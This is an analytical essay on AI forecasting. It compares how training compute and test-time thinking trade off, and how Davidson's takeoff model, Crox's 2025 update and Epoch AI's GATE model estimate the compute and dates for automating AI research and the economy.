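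There is also evidence that newer models can solve tasks that older models cannot solve with extra tokens. If thinking time could fully replace training, a better-trained model would mainly solve the same tasks with fewer tokens. AISI's longer study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compared successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI on six benchmarks, with token limits of 5 million to 50 million. Newer models used fewer tokens on four of the benchmarks, but on all six they reliably solved tasks that older models had not.

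An older model might have solved some of those tasks with a still larger budget. On a sample of only 12 FrontierMath problems, though, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones. The newer models also differ from the older ones in more than training compute, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from training compute.

### Where the exchange stops

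In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggests that a model trained with 1e24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 1e27 if it used 10,000 times as much test-time compute. This is the same rate as Aschenbrenner's, four orders of magnitude of test-time compute for three of training compute. Ord's rate comes from Villalobos and Atkinson's range, in which ten times more test-time compute is equivalent to three to ten times more pre-training, so it is not independent support for Aschenbrenner's. Ord, who has argued elsewhere that recent gains came mainly from longer thinking, adds that performance often levels off after a few orders of magnitude, but that developers keep finding ways to raise that limit. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that a jump of three orders of magnitude is possible, because scores levelled off at some token count in every release period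 he examined.

How soon the gains from more thinking time level off depends partly on whether the model can tell when it is wrong. On HealthBench, which tests replies to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 15 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and about 8 when it was not. Some AI research offers this kind of feedback, such as measuring whether a change makes code run faster, but choosing which experiments are worth running offers much less.

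Accuracy can also fall when a single chain of thought gets too long. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, two fairly small reasoning models, did best on competition mathematics with about 12,000 tokens and became less accurate beyond that. Agents can go much further because they use tools, test their work and summarise what they have done so far, but they run into a related limit.

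*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared long sessions with repeatedly starting again. Suppose one player makes ten times as many independent attempts at a problem as another, and each keeps only the best. The first player will have the better result ten times out of eleven. Odds of ten to one are worth 400 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, so repeated attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, without any learning from one attempt to the next. Jones had noticed a similar pattern in Hex, where a player with twice the compute won about two thirds of the games, as if each side drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won.

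Liu and colleagues gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of fourteen problems, some of them in machine-learning research. Several agents at first improved by more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing from their earlier results was better than starting again. By the largest budgets, all four were still improving in the combined results, but below that rate, so a new attempt would have helped more. In one programming contest, the best human entrants kept improving for days and overtook the agents. On a packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions worked better than using one long session or ten short ones.

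*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found a similar limit in AI research itself, using agents that tried to improve another language model by training it further. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On harder targets, agents with more compute kept refining their initial strategy when the task needed a different one. If the hard part of research is choosing the right approach, a model that lacks the judgement to do so may gain little from thinking longer. These results are for particular agents in 2026, and better methods may extend how far thinking time can replace training, as they have since o1.

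### One demonstration or a million researchers

Even within the range where the exchange works, whether it saves compute depends on how much work the model will do. The total is

total compute = training compute + (test-time compute per task × number of tasks).

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a developer can automate a research task of several hours in two ways. A heavily trained model takes 1e28 FLOP to train and 1e19 FLOP for each task, or ten million tokens at 1e12 FLOP each. A lightly trained model takes a tenth of the training and, at Jones's rate, fifteen times the test-time compute, so 1e27 FLOP to train and 1.5e20 for each task. The totals in FLOP are:

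| Number of research tasks | Heavily trained model | Lightly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0e28 | 1.0e27 |
| 64 million | 1.1e28 | 1.1e28 |
| 1 billion | 2.0e28 | 1.5e29 |

A thousand tasks would be enough to demonstrate that AI can do the research, and the lightly trained model does them with a tenth of the compute that the heavily trained model needs. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the demonstration could come a year earlier. But a million automated researchers completing a thousand tasks each would do a billion tasks, and for that many the lightly trained model needs more than seven times as much total compute as the heavily trained one. The two models use the same amount of compute at about 64 million tasks.

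Epoch AI derives a general rule for dividing compute between training and running a model so as to minimize the total. If a developer can save β orders of magnitude of training compute by using α orders of magnitude more to run the model, training should take α/(α + β) of the total. At Jones's rate, that is 54%. The heavily trained model is close to this when it does a billion tasks, since half its compute goes to training. When it does only a thousand, almost all its compute goes to training, and the developer would do better to train less and let the model think longer, within the range where the tradeoff holds.

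The rule seems to have roughly described OpenAI before o1. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, and Epoch AI estimated that a year at that rate took about as much compute as training a leading model.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI treats the output of an AI workforce as proportional to inference compute multiplied by training compute raised to a power. A developer with more chips can therefore run more copies and also make each copy more productive through better training. A developer who replaces training with thinking time loses that productivity gain from training. Davidson's takeoff model has a separate parameter for the tradeoff between training and thinking time.

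In a report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times more thinking to reach its ability, a given stock of chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first AI systems to match people might then cost more than the people they could replace, as o3 did on the visual puzzles at its higher setting. Ord sees a possible benefit, because policymakers and safety researchers could examine them before the systems had large effects on society.

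Aschenbrenner's estimate of the automated workforce also depends on how many tokens it takes to do an hour of human work. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he supposes that the chips of 2027 could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. He equates one human researcher with 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which gives almost 200 million researchers, or about 100 million after he sets aside half the chips for experiments. But AISI's results suggest that an agent needs something like a million tokens to do an hour of human work. At that rate, the remaining half of the chips would support about half a million automated researchers.

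The comparison is probably too harsh on Aschenbrenner. AISI's budgets include the text an agent reads as well as the text it writes, and rereading text can take much less compute. Even half a million researchers would be over a thousand times the few hundred he counts at a leading laboratory. But the difference is a factor of about 200, which is larger than most of the proposed savings in training compute.

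The average compute needed for a research task may depend mostly on the longest tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models inference compute as the source of automated research labour, fits a heavy-tailed distribution to tasks of more than four hours, meaning that a small share of the tasks can account for a large share of the hours. If token use rises roughly in line with human time, those few tasks would also use much of the compute. Agents also have the most trouble using extra thinking on these tasks.

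Falling prices will help less than they seem to. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though his estimates vary enormously with the method. At that rate, a fifteenfold increase in cost would disappear in about eight months. But the heavily trained model would presumably become cheaper too, so the lightly trained one would still be the more expensive way to run a large workforce.

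A developer may be able to avoid the trade-off between training and thinking time by training each new model to imitate the results of the previous model's slow reasoning, much as Cotra suggested in 2020. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, and its final network scored 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory was yet known to have done this successfully with a general language model. A laboratory that succeeded could do the long thinking once, during training, and then run a large AI workforce with less compute. The compute used for that thinking would count towards the training requirement.

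## Davidson's takeoff model and the update that cut its requirement

Davidson's 2023 model estimates that training an AI that can do practically all cognitive work would take 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The figure comes mostly from Cotra's brain-based anchors and is about thirty times her combined median. Davidson's main addition is that an AI trained with far less compute may still do part of the work of AI research, which would help developers reach 1e36 FLOP sooner.

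In early 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced o3, John Crox reran the model and cut the requirement by a factor of 5,000, to 2e32 FLOP. His calculation includes o1, but o1 accounts for little of the cut. Most of it comes from a change of method, because Crox started from what AI could already do instead of from the brain, as Davidson had.

### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the training compute for AGI and the training compute for an AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson weights the tasks by their economic value in about 2020. His best guess for the gap, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is 10,000. The starting point of 20% is fairly arbitrary. Open Philanthropy explains that one success such as automated driving could reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

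Davidson estimates the size of the gap from seven considerations that point in different directions, including how AI's abilities grow with model size and how animal behaviour changes with brain size. Differences in brain size between people amount to much less than a factor of ten in computation, so if the least able people can do 20% of jobs, the gap could be very narrow. But GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3, and the improvement between them seems smaller than the step from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them, which suggests a gap of more than two orders of magnitude. Scott Alexander's earlier review of the model at Astral Codex Ten gives Davidson's range as one to nine orders of magnitude, with the most weight around four.

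Davidson's central estimate is that going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more compute. The original curve therefore reaches 1% at 1e30 FLOP, 20% at 1e32 and 100% at 1e36, and the model interpolates between these points.

### Feedback from automated research

In the model, as AI does more tasks, it attracts more investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's report, describes the model as macroeconomics-style and calls the gap its most important parameter.

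For algorithms, the model sets "returns to software" at 1.25, so each doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. While people do the research, the inputs grow only as fast as companies hire staff and buy chips. Once AI does it, more efficient algorithms also let the same chips do more AI research, so each improvement adds to the inputs for the next. With returns above one, this makes progress accelerate until a shortage of chips or something else slows it.

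In Crox's rerun, effective compute grows by about five orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2028, and then by about ten in the two years around full automation. Most of that second increase comes in the year after full automation, too late to affect its date. Crox estimates that help from AI before full automation brings that date forward by one to two years.

Because of the feedback, a wider gap makes full automation come earlier if the requirement stays at 1e36. AI starts to do useful research at a lower level of compute, so it has more time to help.

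### Running compute in place of training compute

Davidson's report models a tradeoff between training compute and runtime compute, his term for the compute used to run an AI. Each task requires a certain amount of both. An AI trained with less compute than a task requires can still do it by using more runtime compute, at a set exchange rate, but only if the training shortfall does not exceed a set maximum.

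Suppose the maximum is a factor of 100 and the exchange rate is the one Jones measured in Hex. An AI trained with 1e34 FLOP could then do work that normally requires training with 1e36, but it would use about 250 times as much runtime compute, so a given stock of chips would do about 1/250 as much work. With longer thinking, the first AI able to do everything would arrive earlier by however long effective compute takes to grow a hundredfold. There might still be too few chips at that point to replace the whole workforce.

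Davidson's model, unlike Cotra's formula, can account for o1. It treats an AI that thinks for longer as exchanging extra runtime compute for training compute, and the training requirement stays at 1e36. Crox raised the growth rates of spending and research and lowered the training requirement itself. He left the maximum shortfall and the exchange rate unchanged, though raising the first or improving the second would have been the natural way to update the model for o1.

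This may count some of the benefit of longer thinking twice. Crox estimates the new requirement from the abilities of systems such as o1, and o1's abilities come partly from thinking for longer. The model then allows a further reduction in training if runtime compute increases. The size of the overlap is unclear, but it can't exceed the maximum shortfall.

### How Crox reached 2e32

Crox needed to know the effective compute of the best systems of late 2024 and the share of AI research tasks they could automate.

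Crox started his compute estimate with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose size is public. A standard approximation of six operations per parameter per training token gives about 3e25 FLOP. Crox assumes that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2022, a gain of about 16 times by mid-2024, which raises the figure to roughly 5e26 effective FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so he inferred them from the models' prices and arrived at about 1e27 for o1 and 5e26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Crox calls this method less well grounded, and it is especially doubtful for o1, since OpenAI could charge extra for a new kind of model.

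Crox chose 2.5% for the share, within a range of 1% to 10%, though nobody had measured it. He pointed to RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, on which the best systems of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers working for roughly four hours. He also checked the low end of his range against salaries. If AI can do 1% of the work of a researcher paid $500,000 a year, the researcher should be willing to pay about $500 a month for it, and Crox thought the real figure was probably higher.

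The remaining step is to add the part of the gap that o1 had not yet crossed. Crox takes the whole gap from 1% to 100% as six orders of magnitude. If equal ratios between shares correspond to equal ratios of compute, then

distance from 1% to 2.5% = 2 × log(2.5) / log(20) ≈ 0.6 orders of magnitude

distance from 2.5% to 100% = 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 orders of magnitude

requirement = 1e27 × 10^5.4 ≈ 2.5e32 FLOP.

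Crox gets 2e32, and the small difference probably comes from the exact shape of his curve.

On Davidson's original curve, an AI would need about 4e30 FLOP to automate 2.5% of tasks, around 4,000 times Crox's estimate of o1's compute. If o1 could automate that share, the original curve was too high at its lower end. Crox moved the whole curve down without changing its shape.

### What moved the date

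Crox also replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the interactive version of Davidson's model. Crox left returns to software at 1.25 and made research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, which reproduces the threefold annual gain in algorithms because 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

These are the dates the model gives for AI capable of full economic automation:

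| Change to the model | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in inputs | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The two effects can't simply be added, because each change brings the date forward by less once the other has been made. Crox credits faster inputs with about half of the total change, though his own results suggest somewhat less. Faster inputs alone bring the date forward by about five years, but by only three or four once the requirement is lower. The lower requirement brings it forward by six to eight years, depending on which change is made first.

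*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but those growth rates alone move the model's date only to late 2034. The date of about 2030 also depends on the lower compute requirement, which is based on Crox's judgement about what AI could do in 2024.

The date of 2030 is itself an average over three cases. Crox worked these out in spreadsheets, with growth that slows as training runs become more expensive, except in the aggressive case:

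| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research tasks 2024 systems could automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Gap from 1% to 100%, in orders of magnitude | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Requirement (FLOP) | about 2e30 | 2e32 | 1e35 |
| Growth in compute and algorithms | continues at current rates | slows modestly | slows severely |
| AI can automate practically all tasks | by the end of 2026 | 2027–28 | 2035–36 |

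Crox gives no requirement for the aggressive case, so the 2e30 figure comes from applying the same interpolation to his inputs. In the conservative case, the requirement is only ten times lower than Davidson's. That case's late date results in large part from an assumed collapse in growth, with both compute and algorithmic efficiency eventually improving only 1.5-fold a year. Crox compares this collapse to an "AI winter", a period when funding and progress dry up.

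### What o1 contributes

One way to see how much the cut owes to reasoning models is to leave them out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not use o1's kind of reasoning training, and Crox names it beside o1 as an example of what AI could do in late 2024. These are the requirements that follow from each system at different shares of research tasks:

| Share of AI research tasks | Starting from o1 (1e27) | Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5e26) |
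|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 8e33 | 4e33 |
| 1% | 1e33 | 5e32 |
| 2.5% | 2.4e32 | 1.2e32 |
| 10% | 3e31 | 1.5e31 |
| 15% | 1.6e31 | 8e30 |

With the share held at 2.5%, replacing o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet halves the requirement. The calculation starts from the system's effective compute, so a smaller system that does equally well implies a lower requirement. If OpenAI had never released o1, Crox could have made essentially the same cut with an ordinary model.

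Reasoning training would matter more if o1 could do a larger share of research than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Claude could do 1% and o1 2.5%, using o1 would lower the requirement from 5e32 to 2.4e32, about a factor of two. If o1 could do 10%, the top of Crox's range, and Claude still 1%, the factor would be 17, which is about a third of the total cut in orders of magnitude. The evidence Crox cites doesn't suggest such a large difference. On RE-Bench, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview were both among the best systems, and he reports one human-equivalent figure for the two together.

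Crox's figure of 1e27 for o1's effective compute accounts for the ordinary yearly improvement in algorithms, but not separately for reasoning training. If Epoch AI's tenfold estimate of that training's value also held for research tasks, matching o1 with 2022 methods would take about 1e28 FLOP, ten times as much as Crox assumed. At a share of 2.5%, the requirement would then *rise* to 2.4e33.

The gain from reasoning training counts towards the supply of effective compute, so it is evidence for a lower requirement only if the model can do a higher share of research tasks than that supply predicts. On Crox's curve, if an ordinary model could do 1% of research tasks, a reasoning model worth ten times as much effective compute should do about 4.5%. If it did less, its performance would imply a higher requirement than the ordinary model's did.

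Crox acknowledges that he does not treat any of this in depth. He expects reasoning models to affect mainly the speed of progress. He took the gains from o1 to o3 as a sign that algorithmic progress might rise from threefold a year to tenfold or more, which could make the world resemble his aggressive case. At the tenfold rate, with physical compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute would grow 40-fold a year and go from o1's level to 2e32 in a little over three years instead of about five. Crox did not use this faster rate in his central case.

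### The width of the gap

The table also shows that the choice of 2.5% has a limited effect. Moving the share from 0.25% to 15%, two values that Crox considers possible but outside his main range, changes the requirement about 500-fold, which is equivalent to two and a half years of growth at 12-fold a year. Even the highest figure in the table is less than a hundredth of 1e36.

The size of the gap makes a much larger difference. Davidson fixed the requirement and used the gap to work out when AI would begin to be useful. Crox fixed the lower end and used the gap to work out the requirement, so any error in the gap carries over to the requirement. Varying only the gap, within the range Davidson thought plausible, can produce a large cut, no cut or an increase. If the gap above 20% is one order of magnitude, the narrow end of that range, the requirement falls to about 2e29. If it is nine,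 the requirement is about 2e37, which is higher than the original figure.

Crox could also have explained o1's performance by keeping the requirement at 1e36 and widening the gap. AI would then have started to automate research earlier than Davidson expected, but would have much further to go. The gap from 1% to 100% would be nearly ten orders of magnitude instead of six. That is wider than in Crox's conservative case but within Davidson's range, and it is consistent with what AI could do in 2024.

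However, Davidson thought a lower requirement would probably go with a narrower gap, since AI that can't yet do 20% of tasks must already be fairly close to AGI if AGI needs little compute. One early commenter on the model, who expected a requirement of only 3e29 FLOP, therefore suggested narrowing the gap above 20% from four orders of magnitude to two. With that gap, Crox's calculation gives 2.4e30 FLOP, a hundredth of his central figure. Crox cut the requirement but kept the gap at four orders of magnitude in his central case, although his aggressive case narrows it.

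His calculation also uses a share of research tasks to set a requirement for the whole economy. In Davidson's model, when investors recognize AI's potential, AI can automate 20% of AI research tasks but only 6% of all economic tasks. If the same ratio held in 2024, 2.5% of research tasks would correspond to about 0.75% of economic tasks, and the requirement would be around 1.6e33, six or seven times higher than with the research share.

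Crox argues that the difference hardly affects the date, because effective compute rises by six or seven orders of magnitude in the year after AI fully automates research, which is more than enough to automate the rest of the economy. That may be true of the date if the feedback is as strong as the model assumes. But 2e32 is better read as the compute needed to automate AI research than to automate the economy, which makes it closer to what most later forecasts try to estimate.

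### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Crox described the central case year by year, so some of it can be compared with events. For the end of 2025, he expected AI to be able to automate about 10% of AI research tasks. He also expected AI companies' revenue to grow three- to tenfold, and Anthropic to reach AI Safety Level 3, a level in its safety policy for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

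Anthropic applied the protections for that level as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without having established that the model definitely required them. Crox was, if anything, too cautious about one company's revenue. Gwern Branwen's newsletter *February 2026 News* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its annualised revenue was $14 billion and had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. That growth is closer to the aggressive case, in which revenue rose tenfold or more during 2025, but it comes from a single company that started small. Revenue is also only a loose guide to how much research AI can do.

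He was less accurate about OpenAI's product names, expecting an o4 by the end of the year. OpenAI released a smaller o4-mini in April 2025 but no full o4, then released GPT-5 in August.

The forecast most relevant to reasoning models was that reinforcement learning would keep working in 2025 but start to slow after o3. Crox returned to the subject in early 2026 in *METR Time Horizons*, which uses METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time. This length had been doubling every seven months, but among models released in 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, with no clear slowdown after o3.

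A reader pointed out that the lengths of tasks AI completes 80% of the time follow a different pattern, rising steeply up to o3 and then seeming to return to the earlier slope, as Crox had originally predicted. Some METR staff suspected that measurement noise had inflated the 50% figures for recent models. Crox thought the reader could be right but wanted more data. He still expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would use a sizeable share of training compute and companies could no longer scale it up so cheaply.

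Crox estimates that two years at the faster pace left AI with time horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have produced, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Training compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, so it would grow 9- to 16-fold in two years, close to Epoch AI's separate tenfold estimate for reasoning training. Crox concludes that AI's abilities depend less on compute than he had believed, because companies can find methods that add a lot of capability for a fraction of the training budget.

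That could support a requirement below 2e32, but he did not publish a new figure. His date also did not move much. He gave a median of about three years to AGI, or roughly 2029, which is between the updated model's late 2028 and the 2030 average of his three cases.

The evidence is mixed on whether algorithmic progress itself sped up to tenfold a year, as he had suggested it might. *February 2026 News* lists a paper in which Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025, the same as Crox's central assumption. But the paper is about the falling cost of running AI at a given level of performance, and reasoning training mostly raised the level that AI could reach, so the paper's estimate doesn't rule out the faster rate.

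Crox's cost estimates look too low. In his central case, companies train the leading models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build. When a reader suggested that this figure was becoming too low, Crox agreed that the data centres would very likely cost more, but said the forecast might still be partly right if a single training run used only a small part of them. Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. If that is typical, a final training run takes only about 5% of a laboratory's compute budget, and a requirement for training compute leaves out most of the compute the laboratory has to pay for.

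The aggressive case has AI able to automate practically every economic task by the end of 2026. Crox's median of about three years, given early in 2026, implies that he expected AI to miss that date. A miss would be only weak evidence against the case's requirement of 2e30 effective FLOP. Growing 12-fold a year from o1's 1e27 at the end of 2024, effective compute would reach about 1.4e29 FLOP two years later, less than a tenth of the requirement. The aggressive case relied on automated research to make up the difference, so a miss may only mean that automated research sped up growth less than the case assumed.

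In the central case, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. This is a better test because the two requirements give very different dates for reaching 20%. With a requirement of 2e32 FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI reaches 20% at 2e28 FLOP. At the measured growth rate, effective compute would have passed that level in early 2026. With Davidson's original requirement, AI reaches 20% at 1e32 FLOP, in about 2029.

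Nobody has measured the share in exactly Davidson's sense. But he weights tasks by their value in about 2020, so programming keeps its original weight even as it takes up less of researchers' time. If AI is taking over the programming in AI laboratories, as Wiblin describes, the share has quite possibly passed 20%, and the lower part of Davidson's original curve was too high by several orders of magnitude. The top of the curve is still untested. If an AI automates a fifth of research at 2e28 FLOP, full automation could require 2e32 or 2e36 FLOP, depending on whether the gap between the two is four or eight orders of magnitude.

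## Epoch AI's GATE model, published after o1 and o3

Crox was updating a model from 2023, whereas Epoch AI released a new one, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), on 21 March 2025, three months after OpenAI announced o3. GATE simulates how AI investment and automation reinforce each other in the world economy. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out its equations in *GATE*. They cite OpenAI's page introducing o1, but they put the training requirement for full automation at about 3e36 FLOP, close to Davidson's original figure. The model accounts for longer thinking through separate parameters.

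### From investment to automation

An imaginary "social planner" makes all the decisions in GATE, aiming to maximize the benefit people get from consumption over time. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital (such as factories), AI chips, research on better chips and research on better algorithms. The available chips and the efficiency of the algorithms determine that year's effective compute, which the planner splits between training AI and running it.

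GATE treats all training compute as part of a single run that never ends. The run starts at 5e25 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra, and grows each year by whatever amount the planner assigns to training. Erdil and colleagues think this simplification matters little, because training compute grows so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total. The run covers every stage of training, including reinforcement learning, so an operation used for reasoning training counts the same as one used for pre-training.

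The size of this run, adjusted for longer thinking, sets the share of the world's work that AI can automate:

share automated = 10% + 90% × (log C − log L) / (log T − log L)

C is the adjusted size of the run. T is the requirement, about 3e36 FLOP, and L is the level at which further automation begins, about 3e30 FLOP with the default settings. Below L, the share of tasks automated stays at 10%, which represents work that computers already do. Between L and T, each tenfold increase in C automates another 15% of tasks.

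Automation in GATE raises output, which gives the planner more to invest. This feedback is weaker than the one in Davidson's model, where AI does the research that improves AI. In GATE, research on chips and algorithms depends only on how much the planner spends on it, whether people or AIs do the work. An AI that could replace a laboratory's staff would therefore speed up research only by raising output, which would leave the planner more to spend on research.

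### The default requirement

The default for T is 10^36.5 FLOP, within a range from 10^33 to 10^41. In a two-sentence justification, Erdil and colleagues call the default a rough central estimate from Cotra's 2020 brain-based forecast and base the range on Cotra's distribution. They don't mention o1 or test-time compute there. Epoch AI's online documentation repeats the figure and the reason, and lists T among the parameters that most affect the results.

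The figure is about a hundred times Cotra's combined median of 3e34 FLOP, and the justification does not explain the difference. Adjusting for the base year makes the difference larger, because Cotra's estimate is for training with 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year in between, as Epoch AI has measured, Cotra's median would be about 1e32 FLOP in 2025 terms, which is below GATE's range. If efficiency grew by 70% a year, the slower rate GATE uses for the start of its simulation, the median would be about 2e33 FLOP.

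GATE seems to leave out the algorithmic progress made between 2020 and 2025, rather than count it twice. It uses a compute requirement from 2020, or a higher one, but resets algorithmic efficiency to 1 in 2025, so those five years of progress neither reduce the requirement nor add to the supply. A 2020 requirement can already include a few years of experimenting, but that would account for only part of the omitted progress.

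GATE's T is the compute needed to automate every economically useful task, including physical work, rather than AI research alone. Epoch AI takes no position on which tasks would be automated first, so the model gives no separate requirement for AI research, which may be considerably lower than T. This breadth might justify a figure above Cotra's, though Erdil and colleagues do not make that argument. They acknowledge that physical work may follow different rules, and they leave the robots it would need out of the model.

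GATE is therefore hard to use as a test of whether reasoning models changed anyone's estimate. It had no earlier version to compare with, and its default may be older than the release date suggests. According to the paper's references, the researchers consulted some of their sources, including the one behind the settings for longer thinking, in May 2024, four months before o1-preview. They may have chosen 10^36.5 before reasoning models existed and never revisited it, or they may have considered a lower figure and rejected it. The release shows that researchers who knew about o1 could still publish a requirement of this size and account for longer thinking elsewhere in the model, but it doesn't show that they judged the requirement to be unchanged by o1.

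Epoch AI also had an alternative to basing the requirement on the brain. Its *Direct Approach interactive model* derives the requirement from how quickly trained judges can tell a model's writing from a person's, then adjusts the result because training runs of around 1e25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Evidence from existing systems can therefore change the requirement directly, which it cannot do in GATE's default. A user who thinks o1 made full automation look easier can lower GATE's T by hand, but only to 1e33, which is still above the 2e32 that Crox published in the same year.

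### How longer thinking enters the equations

Inference compute does two jobs in GATE. It runs more AI workers, and it also lets a less trained model do harder tasks. Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), compares this second use to reasoning models. The equation for it is

C = C_T × ι^(1/m).

C_T is the size of the largest training run, and C is the adjusted size that determines the share of tasks automated. ι (the Greek letter iota) is the largest factor by which running compute can be increased and still help. The exponent m is the number of orders of magnitude of running compute that replace one of training compute. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, ι is 100 and m is 2, so a model trained with 1e30 FLOP can do tasks that would otherwise need a training run of 1e31 FLOP.

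The defaults are 100,000 for ι and 2 for m, so running compute can make up for a training run about 316 times too small. Full automation is then possible with a training run of 1e34 FLOP, although the stated requirement remains 3e36 FLOP. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the rate that Crox used, it takes a little over two years to grow by a factor of 316.

Four of the five orders of magnitude in ι represent longer thinking or more attempts, which at the default rate can replace a factor of 100 in training compute. The remaining one comes from giving up the saving that developers get by training a smaller model on more data.

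Using this option makes each AI worker more expensive. GATE calculates the compute needed to match one person on a task for a year as

R = max(1, N / C_T)^m × minimum cost.

N is the training run that would let AI do the task without extra thinking. If the largest run is a tenth of N, the worker costs 100 times the minimum. The minimum itself rises with difficulty, from 1e15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 1e24 for the hardest, which is about 30 times a common estimate of what a human brain does in a year. For the hardest task, and with an invented supply of 1e34 FLOP a year for running AI, the equation gives:

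| Largest training run (FLOP) | Compute per worker per year (FLOP) | Workers the supply can run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1e34 | Task not possible | 0 |
| 1e34 | 1e29 | 100,000 |
| 3e35 | 1e26 | 100 million |
| 3e36 | 1e24 | 10 billion |

In GATE, AI can do the hardest task once a training run reaches 1e34 FLOP, but at that point too few AI workers can run to matter much to the world economy. Further training then cuts the compute needed for the same work by a factor of up to 100,000. The model's planner uses the extra compute only on tasks that need it, so easier tasks still take little. Davidson's model has much the same trade-off, but Epoch AI chose GATE's settings and published them after o1, when a reader might have expected o1 to influence them.

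Both settings come from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates, which included no figure for chain of thought. The two-for-one rate matches their estimate for repeated attempts at problems whose answers are easy to check. GATE combines a fairly poor exchange rate with a very long range and applies both to every kind of work. The long range looks especially doubtful for tasks where an AI gets little feedback on whether it is right.

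The choice of m makes a large difference. Erdil and colleagues allow values from 1 to 4, and with T and ι at their defaults these are the training runs that would be enough for full automation:

| m | Training shortfall that running compute can cover | Training run needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000-fold | 3e31 |
| 1.2, Jones's rate in Hex | 15,000-fold | 2e32 |
| 2, the default | 316-fold | 1e34 |
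| 4 | 18-fold | 2e35 |

Someone impressed by o1 could therefore reduce the necessary training run several hundredfold by changing m from 2 to 1, without changing the official requirement. For the same reason, it is risky to compare GATE's 3e36 with a figure from a model that has no separate term for thinking time. The last column is closer to such a figure because it gives the training that a developer would have to do.

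With the default settings, reasoning models automate nothing at the start of the simulation. The initial training run of 5e25 FLOP, with all the extra thinking GATE allows, is equivalent to about 1.6e28 FLOP, which is 200 times below the level at which the automated share begins to rise. At 12-fold growth a year, the largest run would close that gap in early 2027. AI was already taking over programming in some laboratories before then, which suggests that L is too high for that kind of work. This is weaker evidence about the whole curve, because programming is a small part of the world economy and GATE's 10% already includes decades of ordinary computing.

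The equation may also be a poor fit for what happened in 2024. Erdil and colleagues concede that a single measure of effective compute cannot separate discoveries that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from those that create new ones. In GATE, extra inference compute always extends a trained model's capabilities by the same maximum factor. But o1 gained far more from extra inference compute than GPT-4o did. A value of ι that rises as training methods improve would represent this better, but GATE keeps ι constant.

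### The 2034 date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduces that forecasting group's own model, reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters. When Epoch AI released GATE, it said that even with cautious assumptions about research, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

GATE's documentation says the model's predictions are "not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts" and are conditional on its structure and settings. It recommends using GATE to study the general course of automation, and calls the specific numbers much less reliable.

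With the default settings, GATE's planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Actual spending on AI computing in 2024 was around $200 billion by the model's own estimate, about a hundredth as much. Epoch AI calls the result unrealistic. The planner spends so much partly because the model assumes that AI is certain to automate everything eventually, and that the planner collects all the benefits of research, which a real company would share with its competitors. GATE has optional settings that weaken both assumptions.

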